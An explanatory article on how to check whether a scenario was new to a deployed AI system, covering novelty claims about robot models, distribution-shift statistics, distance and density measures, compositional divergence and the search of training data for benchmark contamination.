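# How to establish that a scenario was new to a deployed AI system

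## What it means to call a scenario new to an AI system

A machine learning system gets its abilities from training data, which here means everything that shaped its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Once deployed, it meets situations that its developers may never have recorded. Observers credit its successes in these situations to generalization, which is correct behaviour on cases that were not in the training data, and often blame its failures on the strangeness of the situation. Both explanations rest on a novelty claim, which is the claim that the scenario was new to the system. Novelty claims are common in product announcements and research papers, but they are harder to check than they appear.

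In April 2026 Physical Intelligence, a company that builds AI models for robots, announced a model that controls several kinds of robot from instructions in ordinary language. According to the announcement, *π0.7* (2026), the model could perform tasks that "were never seen in its training data". In one test the robot had to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. The researchers wondered where the robot had learned what an air fryer was, and after a lot of searching they found two episodes, recorded in a home, in which a robot pushes an air fryer's basket shut, along with some data in DROID, an open-source collection of robot recordings. They thought pretraining on images and text from the web had probably contributed too.

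Whether the original claim was true depends on what it meant.

### The four parts of a novelty claim

A claim that a scenario was new to a system must first specify which version of the system it means. A robot running π0.7, told only to load the sweet potato, did part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The researchers later used those spoken steps to train a second model that issues the commands, and the two models together did the task without a human coach. All three setups are called π0.7, but the last includes a model trained on this task.

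A claim that a scenario is new also needs to specify which data it was absent from. "We collected no demonstrations of this" is a much weaker statement than "nothing like this is in the training data". The technical paper *π0.7* (2026) makes the more careful claim that the company's robot data held no episodes of the kitchen appliance tasks, and reports that similar appliances appeared in recordings of humans and in outside datasets.

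Whether a scenario counts as new also depends on the standard of similarity. Closing an air fryer is not the same as loading one, but both involve the same object and some of the same movement. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) makes the standard an explicit part of the definition. Anyone who calls something novel must supply a function that measures dissimilarity and a threshold below which two situations count as the same, and both depend on the task. The paper's worked example is CartPole, a standard exercise in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Under the paper's measure, changing the pushing force makes the world novel, but starting the pole at a different angle does not.

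Last, the claim needs a date. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (2025) informally describes novelty as something unknown to another thing "at a moment in time". Boult and colleagues likewise compare each situation with everything the agent has encountered up to a given time, whether or not the agent remembers it. For most AI models the relevant date is the training cut-off, after which no new material entered the training data. Once a video of a robot loading an air fryer is online, it can end up in the next model's training data.

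*Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) calls novelty "an agent-specific concept", because the record differs from one system to another. A checkable version of the air fryer claim would be roughly that, at its release, π0.7 without the added command model had trained on no episode in which a robot puts food into an air fryer. Someone with access to the data could confirm or refute that claim, though it is much less impressive than the original.

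### Where exposure comes from

Large models usually go through several rounds of training, and a scenario can appear in any of them. In pretraining, a model learns from a very large, general body of material, typically by predicting the next word of a text or a missing part of it. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set, often demonstrations of the behaviour the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and a reward signal makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. The model's exposure at this stage comes largely from its own attempts, so a search of the documents the developer collected would miss it.

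A system can also be exposed to a scenario through recordings of other models. Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning to train specialist models to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes, then included recordings from that training in the data for π0.7. An auditor who looked only at human demonstrations would miss these recordings.

A deployed system also receives information at run time, including the user's prompt, notes saved from earlier sessions, documents fetched by a retrieval tool, and web search results. This information doesn't change the weights, so it isn't training data, but it can give the system instructions for a scenario it would otherwise have to work out. The coached robot received this kind of help, as does a language model that has no training data about last week's storm but reads three news reports of it before answering. *From Approximation to Emergence*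 (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, treats in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from material in its prompt, as both a tool for unfamiliar inputs and a risk. Crediting a success to what the model learned in training therefore requires a log of everything the system received at run time.

A scenario that was new to a system when a customer first encountered it may not be new to the next version, because developers can train that version on data collected at run time. Physical Intelligence turned its coaching sessions into training data, and a developer who trains on user conversations does much the same on a larger scale.

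### Distribution shift

The statistical vocabulary for all this starts from the idea that training cases and later cases each come from a probability distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system trained on and the data it meets in use. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, write it as

P(X, Y | E = e_s) ≠ P(X, Y | E = e_t),

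where X is the input, Y the correct label, and E the environment, with e_s the source of the training data and e_t the target where people use the system. The joint probability is the product of two factors, P(X), how often each input turns up, and P(Y | X), which label is correct for a given input. Either factor can change.

In the most common case, which researchers call covariate shift, only the inputs change. Liu and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learns to recognize chairs and bikes from photographs and then has to recognize them in paintings. A painted chair is still a chair, so the correct labels stay the same, but accuracy may fall.

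The other main kind involves classes that were never in the training data. If the same classifier is given a picture of a kettle, every label it can give is wrong, and the best it can do is flag the picture as unknown. Much of the older research on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs from a different distribution than the training data, held some categories back from training and then tested on them. *OODBench* (2026) explains why this doesn't work for models that train on images and text from the open web. Those models have no closed list of categories, so nobody can verify that a given category was missing from the training data.

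A scenario can also be new because the right answer has changed while the input has stayed the same. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, call this label shift. Their example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but a compliment in a mascara review. Liu and colleagues use the same term for a change in how often each label occurs, so the meaning depends on the paper. For language models, *From Approximation to Emergence* lists the task rule, the prompt style, the tool interface and the safety policy among the things that can change after pretraining. A customer service model may have processed the same refund request thousands of times, but never under this month's refund policy.

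The label "out-of-distribution" (OOD) tells readers little unless they also know how the test data were chosen. *Estimating Semantic Similarity between In-Domain and Out-of-Domain Samples* (Pokharel and Agrawal, 2023) tabulated 18 papers that used "out-of-domain" or "out-of-distribution". Eleven tested on a different dataset for the same task, three tested on another part of the same dataset, and four combined the two. The label is also harder to apply to a single scenario, because a shift is a relation between two distributions and a scenario is only one case. Almost any long text is improbable word for word, so calling one input OOD always involves a measure of distance and a cut-off.

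### Rare, absent, unfamiliar, difficult

A rare scenario is not necessarily new to an AI system, though people often use "new" to mean rare. A total solar eclipse is rare at any one place, but the web is full of eclipse photographs, so an image model trained on the web should have no trouble with another. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tests code generation in esoteric programming languages, with mainstream languages as the familiar baseline. Few people write programs in esoteric languages, but manuals and sample programs are online, so rarity alone does not show that these languages are new to a model.

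Something common in the world, such as a typo, can also be new to a model. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-4 had written without typos, so the training data almost certainly contained none. They then examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity down into separate features. When every word of a story contained a typo, nearly 30% more features became active than with clean text, so by that measure typos were unfamiliar to the model.

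Text can also be unfamiliar to a model even when similar text was very likely in the training data. The same researchers added typos to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and gave it to Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model whose extensive pretraining must have included plenty of misspelled text. The correct answers had not changed, but with typos in just 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to about 51%. Extra features again became active, though the feature count is an imperfect measure of unfamiliarity because it depends on the text used to train the autoencoder. The accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano, an OpenAI reasoning model, fell from about 91% to 86%, even though most of its written reasoning suggested that it had detected the typos.

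Novelty is also separate from difficulty. In CartPole, Boult and colleagues changed the gravity and the length of the pole, and a near-optimal program that still assumed the old values balanced the pole just as well. Text classification gives less clear examples. Pokharel and Agrawal fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on the question-answering dataset CommonsenseQA, and its accuracy on held-out questions from that dataset was 0.49. The same model scored 0.84 on QASC, a dataset absent from the fine-tuning. A BERT model fine-tuned on WNLI, a small set of inference problems, scored only 0.42 on WNLI's own test questions. BERT thus did well on QASC, which was new, and badly on WNLI, which was familiar, though "new" here refers only to the fine-tuning data, not BERT's pretraining.

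Some definitions of novelty include difficulty. *RAPid-Learn* (2022), which concerns planning agents, defines a novelty as something the agent cannot derive from its reasoning or experience, and assumes that it will make the agent's plan fail. Under that definition, a robot that succeeds at the first attempt has not met a novelty, so the term cannot describe successes. It seems better to separate novelty from difficulty, and *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) points out that frameworks based on dissimilarity, including Boult and colleagues', do not measure complexity. The distinction affects how one reads results such as those in the *π0.7* paper, which gives success rates often above 90% on seen tasks and between 60% and 80% on unseen ones. That gap suggests that the labels "seen" and "unseen" reflect a real difference, but if the unseen tasks were also harder,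 novelty explains only part of the gap.

### Examples and descriptions

In 2025 a Google team asked a two-armed robot to "slam dunk" a toy basketball, and it did so on its first try. *How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models* (Meares, 2025) quotes Carolina Parada, the head of robotics at Google DeepMind, as saying that the robot "had never seen anything related to basketball". According to the same article, the team made the robot's model by fine-tuning Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model, with robot data. Gemini 2.0's training data almost certainly included material about basketball, because without it the instruction to "slam dunk" would have been useless. Google DeepMind (2025) credits "Gemini's world understanding" for success on tasks that were not in the model's training. The two statements are consistent only if "training" means training on robot demonstrations.

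An example presents a scenario in the form the system will encounter, together with the behaviour. For a robot, this means camera images and arm movements. A description, such as a news report, a story or a manual, is about the scenario. Text about basketball can supply the goal of a slam dunk, but not the joint movements, which the robot had to produce without having practised this task. The achievement was therefore real, but narrower than the quotation suggests.

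The difference between a demonstration of a scenario and a description of it is smaller for a language model, because the model's input and output are themselves text. A newspaper account of a telephone fraud that explains what the caller wanted and how the bank clerk detected the fraud contains most of what a chatbot would need to answer a customer in the same position, which makes it nearly a demonstration. Fiction can be as informative, but the model may reproduce the plot when the facts call for something else. A claim that a scenario was new to a system containing a language model should therefore cover both demonstrations and descriptions. Often the accurate claim will be that the training data contained many descriptions of the scenario but no demonstrations.

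### Shifts that nobody checked

Much of the research on generalization has skipped this work. Hupkes and colleagues collected 449 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics, whose titles or abstracts mentioned generalization, and classified the 619 experiments in them. For each experiment, they recorded why the researchers tested generalization, what type they tested, what kind of data shift they used, where the shift came from, and between which stages of training and testing it occurred. The journal version, *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (2023), covers over 700 experiments.

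Hupkes and colleagues used the category "assumed shift" for studies in which researchers claimed to test generalization but neither checked how the test data related to the training data nor had earlier research to rely on. Sometimes general knowledge of language made the shift plausible. Sometimes the researchers had no access to the training data, as with many models tested on BIG-bench, a large collaborative benchmark. In other cases they had the data but published no extensive analysis of it. The share of assumed shifts rose over the five years that the survey tracked, and most of them occurred where researchers tested a pretrained model directly, without further training. Hupkes and colleagues saw this as "a movement of the field in the wrong direction" and suspected that ever larger training corpora, many of them closed, were the main cause. Their figures stop in 2022 and cover only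 language research, so they don't show how common assumed shifts are now, though direct testing of pretrained models is certainly still common.

In a classic psychology test, researchers ask a child for the plural of an invented word such as "wug", and they can be almost certain that the child has never heard it. Hupkes and colleagues note that researchers cannot be as certain with a language model, because without the training data they cannot tell whether the invented words were in it. In December 2023, the language researcher Anna Rogers argued from this kind of difficulty that nobody had yet established that large language models had any abilities beyond their training data, and that the field lacked a method for doing so. Her argument appeared in a keynote abstract in the workshop proceedings *GenBench* (2023).

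Models have improved enormously since then, but the problem of method remains. Even with access to its own data, the *π0.7* team found it hard to determine which tasks were truly "seen" or "unseen", because related skills might appear elsewhere in the dataset under another label or as part of another task. The team argues that this may not matter much, since a user can simply ask for the new task even if the model is "remixing" skills it already has. That is reasonable for a customer who wants a sweet potato cooked. It does not help someone who has to predict how the robot will do with the next appliance, because that depends on how close the necessary skills are to those in the training data.

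## Measuring how far a scenario lies from the training data

A scenario is new to a system if it is far enough from everything in the training data, so checking a novelty claim requires a way to measure that distance. Statisticians have good tools for showing that two large collections of cases differ, but a novelty claim usually concerns a single case, and it is harder to show that one case differs from a collection.

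### One case, two distributions

Suppose that 10% of the images in a driving system's training data show rain, and that 40% of the images its cameras record in a new city do. A single rainy image is only weak evidence that it came from the new city's distribution, because it is only four times as likely under that distribution as under the training distribution. A batch of 100 images with 40 rainy ones is much stronger evidence. Under the training distribution, the expected number is about 10, with a standard deviation of 3, so 40 would be extremely unlikely, provided that the images come from separate trips and don't all show the same shower.

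The same problem arises whenever an input has positive probability under both distributions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that perfect detection is impossible in general if the two distributions overlap in this way. Text distributions nearly always overlap, since people can write almost any sentence almost anywhere. The exception is an input that the training distribution could not have produced. Suresh and colleagues came close to this case by training a model on stories without typos, but they knew what the training distribution could not produce from how the stories were made, and could not have learned it from a statistical test on one input.

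Reducing each input to a single score can hide differences from the training data. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that, under a mild condition, some other distributions produce exactly the same spread of scores as the training distribution. A test that relies on the score will flag inputs from those distributions no more often than inputs from the training distribution. For example, a test based on image brightness could not detect that all the cars were now driving on the left.

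### A two-sample test, step by step

Two-sample tests can check whether a batch of deployment data and a batch of training data come from the same distribution. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared many of these tests on images. One of them uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity of items within each batch to the similarity of items across the two batches.

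1. Take m images from the same source as the training data, and n images from deployment. The first batch should consist of images that the model did not train on, because a network may treat images it has memorized differently.
2. Convert each image into a short list of numbers, for example with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input. Rabanser and colleagues used 32 numbers per image. The MMD test did poorly on raw pixels.
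3. Compute the similarity of every pair of images a and b as κ(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ), where σ is the median distance between images in the two batches together. Identical images score 1 and very different ones score close to 0.
4. Add the average similarity within each batch and subtract twice the average similarity between the batches:

MMD² = [1/(m(m−1))] Σ_{i≠j} κ(x_i, x_j) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σ_{i≠j} κ(x′_i, x′_j) − [2/(mn)] Σ_{i,j} κ(x_i, x′_j),

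where x stands for the training-source images and x′ for the deployment images.

5. Mix all the images together, deal them at random into new batches of m and n, and compute the MMD² again. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the result is at least as large as the original one.

If the average similarity is 0.60 within the training batch, 0.64 within the deployment batch and 0.50 between them, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.24. If 12 of 1,000 shuffles reach 0.24, the p-value is 0.012, and we conclude at the usual 5% level that the distributions differ. With a single deployment image, n is 1, and the second term of the formula divides by zero because there are no pairs to compare. Rabanser and colleagues say that their approach cannot decide whether any given sample is in or out of distribution.

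They tried the tests on simulated shifts, such as added noise, rotated images and missing classes, in two standard image collections. The MMD test with its best representation detected 20% of the shifts from 10 images, 43% from 100 and 61% from 1,000. A simpler test, which compares a classifier's output probabilities one class at a time, detected 19%, 47% and 70% from the same numbers of images, and 79% from 10,000. When only a tenth of the images had changed, the simpler test missed about a third of the shifts even with 10,000 images. These tests would probably not detect a new scenario that turns up once in a thousand cases.

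A significant result also doesn't mean that anything important has changed. The same tests found a shift between the official training and test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers had assumed was split at random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. The shift was real, with a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the sixes, but it didn't harm the classifier. The result can also depend on the second step. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) points out that two-sample tests "can give different results" in different representations.

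### The convex hull

For a single scenario, the alternative is to drop the second distribution and measure where the scenario lies relative to the training items. Each item becomes a point x_i with d coordinates, one for each variable. A common definition says that a model interpolates when a new point lies inside the convex hull of the N training points and extrapolates when it lies outside. The hull is the set of all their weighted averages:

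Hull = { λ₁x₁ + … + λ_N x_N : every λ_i ≥ 0, and λ₁ + … + λ_N = 1 }.

With one variable, the convex hull of the training data is the range from the smallest value to the largest. With two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

The definition stops being useful in high dimensions, because nearly every new point falls outside the hull of the training data. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of N others tends to 1 if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. For 100 dimensions this threshold is about 11 trillion points, and even a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions.

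Almost all of the volume of a high-dimensional object lies near its surface. In a 100-dimensional ball, 99.4% of the volume is in the outermost 5% of the radius. A new point therefore almost always lies further out than every training point in some direction. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) concludes that generalization in high dimensions requires extrapolation even when the training and test data come from the same distribution.

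Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They randomly selected some of the 512 features that an image classifier computes for photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. With 10 features, 90% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. This fell to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30. These were ordinary test images, so lying outside the hull is no evidence that an image is new in any interesting sense.

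Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that in the last hidden layer of typical networks most test points do lie inside the hull. He also found that hull membership was the wrong criterion, because measures of closeness to the training data were more strongly related to accuracy. Hull membership can also mislead because a point inside the hull may be far from all the training data. If a system was trained on temperatures from −10 to 0 degrees and from 30 to 40 degrees, 15 degrees is inside the hull, though the nearest training case is 15 degrees away.

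### Density and nearest neighbours

A density estimate would catch that gap. The usual method places a small bump K of width h on each training point and takes the average height of the bumps at the new point:

f(x) = [1/(N h^d)] Σ_i K((x − x_i)/h).

A scenario counts as unfamiliar if its estimated density f(x) is below a threshold. The analyst has to choose both the threshold and the bandwidth h, and the amount of data needed for a good estimate grows very quickly with the number of variables d. Low density also doesn't distinguish scenarios that were rare in the training data from those that were absent. Finally, density depends on the scale of the variables. Replacing income with its logarithm can reverse the order of two people by density, although nothing about them has changed.

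The simplest measure is the distance to the nearest training item, min_i ‖x − x_i‖. Unlike the others, it identifies a particular item that a person can inspect. People often use it to search text corpora, measuring distances between embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). But a distance of 2.46 can't be interpreted on its own, and one stray training item can make a whole region look familiar.

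Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, turned this distance into a usable scale for environmental maps. Researchers who map soil or species over whole continents often have no samples from large regions. A global map of soil nematodes, for example, included predictions for central Africa with no training data from there. The usual uncertainty estimates may not reveal this problem. Meyer and Pebesma illustrated this with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. Its prediction interval stayed equally wide however far the input was from the training data.

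Their dissimilarity index (DI) takes four steps. They divide each variable by its standard deviation in the training data, multiply it by its importance in the trained model, find the distance d_k from the new location k to the nearest training point, and divide by the average distance d̄ between training points:

DI_k = d_k / d̄.

In one example, the nearest training point is 2.46 away and the average distance is 2.29, so the index is 2.46 / 2.29 = 1.07. An index of 0 means that the location matches a training point exactly.

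The "area of applicability" is the set of locations where the index stays below a threshold. Meyer and Pebesma intended the model's cross-validation error to hold on average within this area. Cross-validation repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest, so they computed each training point's index relative to the data used for training when that point was tested. They tried several thresholds on 972 simulated mapping tasks with known true values, and the 95th percentile of the training points' index values worked best. The actual error differed from the cross-validation error by only 0.002 on average inside the area, and was considerably larger outside it.

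Later software changed some details. *waywiser* (2023) sets the threshold at the 75th percentile of the training values plus 1.5 times the interquartile range. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) also counts how many training points lie within the threshold distance, which helps when a single stray training item lies close to the scenario.

The index seems to me the most useful of these measures for a safety argument, because its threshold can be interpreted in terms of error.

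However, the index can miss differences in variables that hardly varied in the training data. Its importance weights come from the trained model, which gives such variables hardly any weight. If all the training sites lie at about the same altitude, the model cannot learn that altitude matters, and the index may rate a much higher site as similar to the training data.

### New combinations of familiar parts

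Many scenarios are new only in how they combine familiar parts. A robot may have handled vegetables and air fryers without ever putting a vegetable in an air fryer. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) introduces a measure for this case. It distinguishes atoms, the basic parts of an example, from compounds, the ways those parts combine.

Suppose a model trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" The test questions are "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" and "Who produced Inception?" Every part of the test questions occurs in training, equally often, but the verbs have swapped places. To put a number on this, Keysers and colleagues compare the frequencies p_k in the training set with the frequencies q_k in the test set:

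C_α(P‖Q) = Σ_k p_k^α q_k^(1−α).

Atom divergence is 1 − C_0.5, computed over atoms, and compound divergence is 1 − C_0.1, computed over compounds. If only the pairing of question form and verb counts as a compound, the film example has an atom divergence of 0 and a compound divergence of 1. If half of the test questions used the training pairings, the compound divergence would be about 0.46. The small exponent makes a compound's presence in the training data matter more than its frequency. A compound that makes up 1% of the training set contributes a factor of 0.01^0.1, or 0.63, while an absent one contributes 0.

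Keysers and colleagues applied the measure to 239,357 questions that they had generated from known rules. In one split, no test question had a pattern that occurred in training, yet the compound divergence was only 0.005. The splits they built to maximize compound divergence reached about 0.7, with an atom divergence of 0.02.

*-CFQ* (2020) reports that at that level the accuracy of a Transformer, the network design behind most language models, was below 20%, compared with over 98% on a random split. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) reports that its findings contradict the negative correlation between compound divergence and accuracy. In its experiments, Transformers generalized better when the training data contained more different ways of building each type of phrase. A large compound divergence therefore shows that the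 combinations are new, but not that they are hard.

The measure describes a whole test set. The equivalent for one scenario is to list its parts and check which combinations of them occur in the training data. That requires deciding what the parts are, which was easy for Keysers and colleagues because they wrote the rules, but nobody has a list of parts for kitchens.

### Choosing the representation

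All of these measures depend on how one describes the scenario. For example, a driving system might have four training drives, each scored from 0 to 10 on four variables, including speed (in tens of kilometres per hour) and grip (how well the tyres hold the road).

| Drive | Brightness | Traffic | Speed | Grip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Training 2 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| Training 3 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
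| Training 4 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| New drive | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The new drive takes place on a bright, busy road with a sheet of clear ice on it. In brightness and traffic, its nearest neighbour is the fourth training drive, at a distance of 1. The average distance between training drives is 6.83, so the dissimilarity index, without rescaling or weights, is 0.15, which makes the new drive very familiar. In speed and grip, its nearest neighbour is the third training drive, at a distance of 7. The average distance between training drives is then 2.39, so the index is 2.93, which puts the new drive far outside the training data.

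The variables used to measure distance should depend on what the system has to get right. Brightness and traffic matter for recognizing pedestrians, while speed and grip determine when to brake. A claim that a car braked correctly in a new situation should therefore rest on distance measured in speed and grip. The same applies in materials science, where *Artificial intelligence-guided design of high-entropy materials from bulk to nanoscale* advises against defining a model's domain by chemical composition alone, because cooling rate or grain size may also matter, depending on the property the model predicts.

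Anyone using a general-purpose embedding still has to choose which differences between texts matter. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) used sentence embeddings to compare datasets of opinions to be classified as positive, negative or neutral. Yelp reviews and a dataset called DynaSent scored 89 on a similarity scale where 100 means identical. But a model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews classified 89% of the Yelp examples correctly and only 47% of those in DynaSent, which includes sentences that people wrote to fool models. The embeddings evidently reflected the subject matter but not what made the sentences difficult.

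Whoever makes the claim should also fix the representation before knowing how the system performed, because a large enough choice of variables can make almost any scenario look near to the training data or far from it. They can then use held-out cases to test whether errors grow with the chosen distance.

### New in the world, in the observation, or to the agent

In the icy road example, the car's cameras may not be able to detect clear ice. The theory of Boult and colleagues accounts for this by separating three kinds of novelty. The agent never has direct access to the state of the world, w. A perceptual operator P, which covers sensors and any processing outside the agent, turns w into an observation x = P(w), which the agent maps to an internal state and an action. E_t is the record of all world states that the agent has encountered up to time t.

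A state w* is a world novelty if it differs enough from every state in the record:

min_{w ∈ E_t} D_w(w, w*) > δ_w.

It is an observation novelty if the same holds for what the agent can observe, using a separate dissimilarity function D_o and threshold δ_o. It is an agent novelty if the agent cannot match the observation to any of its internal states, or assigns it to a state reserved for unfamiliar inputs.

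A scenario can be novel in some of these three senses but not others. Clear ice that no sensor registers is a world novelty but not an observation novelty, which Boult and colleagues call imperceptible. If the car has a sensor for wheel slip, the ice becomes an observation novelty, but the novelty is ignored if the software treats the reading as normal. A transmission fault that scrambles the picture of an ordinary street is a faux novelty, because only the observation is new. Detectors that compute a score from a model's features are meant to turn observation novelties into agent novelties.

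Boult and colleagues measure the consequences separately, as regret, which is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best possible action. A world novelty with almost no regret is a managed novelty. In CartPole, the pole-balancing exercise, the program observes only the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. Changing gravity caused the program little trouble, but a steady sideways force on the cart did cause trouble, because it changes which way the program should push.

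A car that drives straight across a patch of clear ice has been in a situation that was new in the world, but its software did what it always does. The success shows that the usual behaviour happened to be adequate, but it is weak evidence of how the system responds to unfamiliar inputs.

The theory is difficult to apply in full. Boult and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, only an oracle with access to the complete record and the right dissimilarity function can determine that a world state is truly novel. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) objects that defining novelty relative to an agent makes comparing agents impossible, since two agents face the same novelty only if they have had identical experiences. It instead defines novelty as a change in the environment. That definition suits a benchmark that ranks several agents,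 but whether a scenario was new to one deployed system depends on that system's own record.

### When the outlying group turns out to be familiar

A category that researchers hold back from training may still be similar to the rest of the data. Yuan and colleagues found a similarity score of 85 between IMDb and SST, two collections of film reviews. Many earlier studies had used one as the familiar dataset and the other as the unfamiliar one.

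The most thorough check comes from materials science. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) tested models on over 700 splits of three large databases. Each split left out from training all materials with a shared property, such as a given element, any element from a given row or column of the periodic table, or a given crystal symmetry. The models then predicted the formation energy of those materials, the energy gained or lost when a compound forms from its elements.

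The models did surprisingly well. On one database, the best graph neural network scored an R² above 0.95 (1 is perfect) for 85% of the elements left out. A much simpler model built from decision trees did so for 68%. To find out why, Li and colleagues placed the materials on a two-dimensional map derived from each model's representation and estimated the density of the training data at every test point. They called a test point representationally out-of-distribution only if that density was below a threshold.

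By this measure, most of the 700 splits had test data in regions that the training data covered well. The main text gives no exact count, but it shows the shares for five splits.

| Materials left out of training | Share of test data within training coverage |
|---|---|
| Containing any element from the fifth row of the periodic table | 93% |
| Containing five or more elements | 92% |
| Containing magnesium | 76% |
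| Containing oxygen | 13% |
| Containing hydrogen | 13% |

For materials with five or more elements, 92% of the test data lay inside the training coverage. Large models' success on these materials therefore looks more like interpolation than the emergent ability other researchers had described. In the journal version of the study, Li and colleagues (2025) conclude that most OOD tests of this kind "reflect interpolation, not true extrapolation".

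Part of the explanation is how each model represents an element. The graph network describes an atom by properties such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table, so a missing element such as magnesium lies among its chemical neighbours. A language model in the study received each element only as a symbol in a text, with no description connecting it to the others, and it did worst on most of the splits that left out one element. Crystal symmetry was a poor guide to novelty for a different reason. A slight distortion moves a cubic crystal into another symmetry class, so removing every cubic crystal still leaves near-copies in the training data.

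The exact percentages deserve some caution because they depend on the density threshold and on a map that reduces many dimensions to two. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight techniques for making such maps to the corners of a high-dimensional cube, where every point lies outside the hull of the others. All eight lost that information and made the points look interpolated. Density also predicted error imperfectly for individual materials.

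The models' behaviour suggests that the distinction is real. On materials with five or more elements, more training data steadily reduced the error. On hydrogen compounds, which lay mostly outside the coverage, the error increased fivefold when the training set grew from 10,000 to a million materials.

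## Searching the training data for the scenario

The most direct way to check whether a scenario was new to a system is to search the training data for it. Researchers developed methods for doing this mainly to find contamination, meaning test material or its equivalent in the training data, but the methods work for any scenario that someone can write down.

A search can turn up exact or semantic duplicates. An exact duplicate is a training item that contains the test item word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate is worded differently but poses the same underlying problem, so learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. Computers can easily find exact duplicates, but finding semantic duplicates requires reading candidate training items.

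### From matching strings to reading candidates

The method that takes the least compute is a search for shared strings. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and a typical filter flags any training document that shares a 13-gram with a test question. Developers use such filters for decontamination, the removal of test material before training. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) surveys the reports on nine major models. Every specific method named in those reports matched wording alone, with n-gram lengths from 10 to 20. Only the report on Google's Gemini 2.5 mentioned filtering by meaning, and it gave no details.

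Light editing defeats these filters. If someone changes every thirteenth word of a question, 92% of the words stay the same, but no 13-gram matches the original. Searching for shorter n-grams would catch the edited copy, but it would also flag unrelated documents that share a stock phrase.

Fuzzy matching tolerates some editing. It breaks each text into short overlapping pieces and computes the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pieces that two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. Comparing every pair this way would take too long, so programs estimate the similarity with a method called MinHash. They give each piece a random number, keep only the smallest number for each text, and repeat this many times. The share of repetitions in which two texts have the same smallest number approximates their Jaccard similarity. Fuzzy matching still misses paraphrases and translations,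 which share few pieces, and short texts inside long ones. If a question has 100 pieces and a web page contains the whole question among 1,000 pieces, the similarity is only 0.1.

Embedding search finds text in the corpus that is similar in meaning to the test item. It embeds the test item and every chunk of the corpus, then returns the chunks with the highest cosine similarity to the test item. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Spiesberger and colleagues did this for Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish its training data. They embedded a random 1% of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data (fine-tuning examples and reinforcement learning tasks). The text came to about 260 gigabytes, and embedding it took two days on eight GPUs.

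Problems with similar embeddings aren't always duplicates. Among pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8, only 60% to 85% were duplicates. Duplicates can also rank far below the closest match. For CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, the closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the problems, and many more duplicates ranked lower.

A person or a model therefore has to read the candidates. For each problem, Spiesberger and colleagues took 100 candidates from each of five training datasets and asked a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to judge whether each was a duplicate. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, reviewed the pairs the first flagged. The researchers also labelled 190 pairs by hand to check the judge. The judge accepted at least 96% of the pairs they considered the same task, and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. But when the test problem was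 a special case of the training problem, it missed 30.4% of the pairs in CodeForces and 16.5% in MBPP, a set of beginners' Python exercises.

### Duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

The search found semantic duplicates for 75.9% of the 468 CodeForces problems and for every MBPP problem. Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because the judge missed some duplicates and the search covered only part of the corpus.

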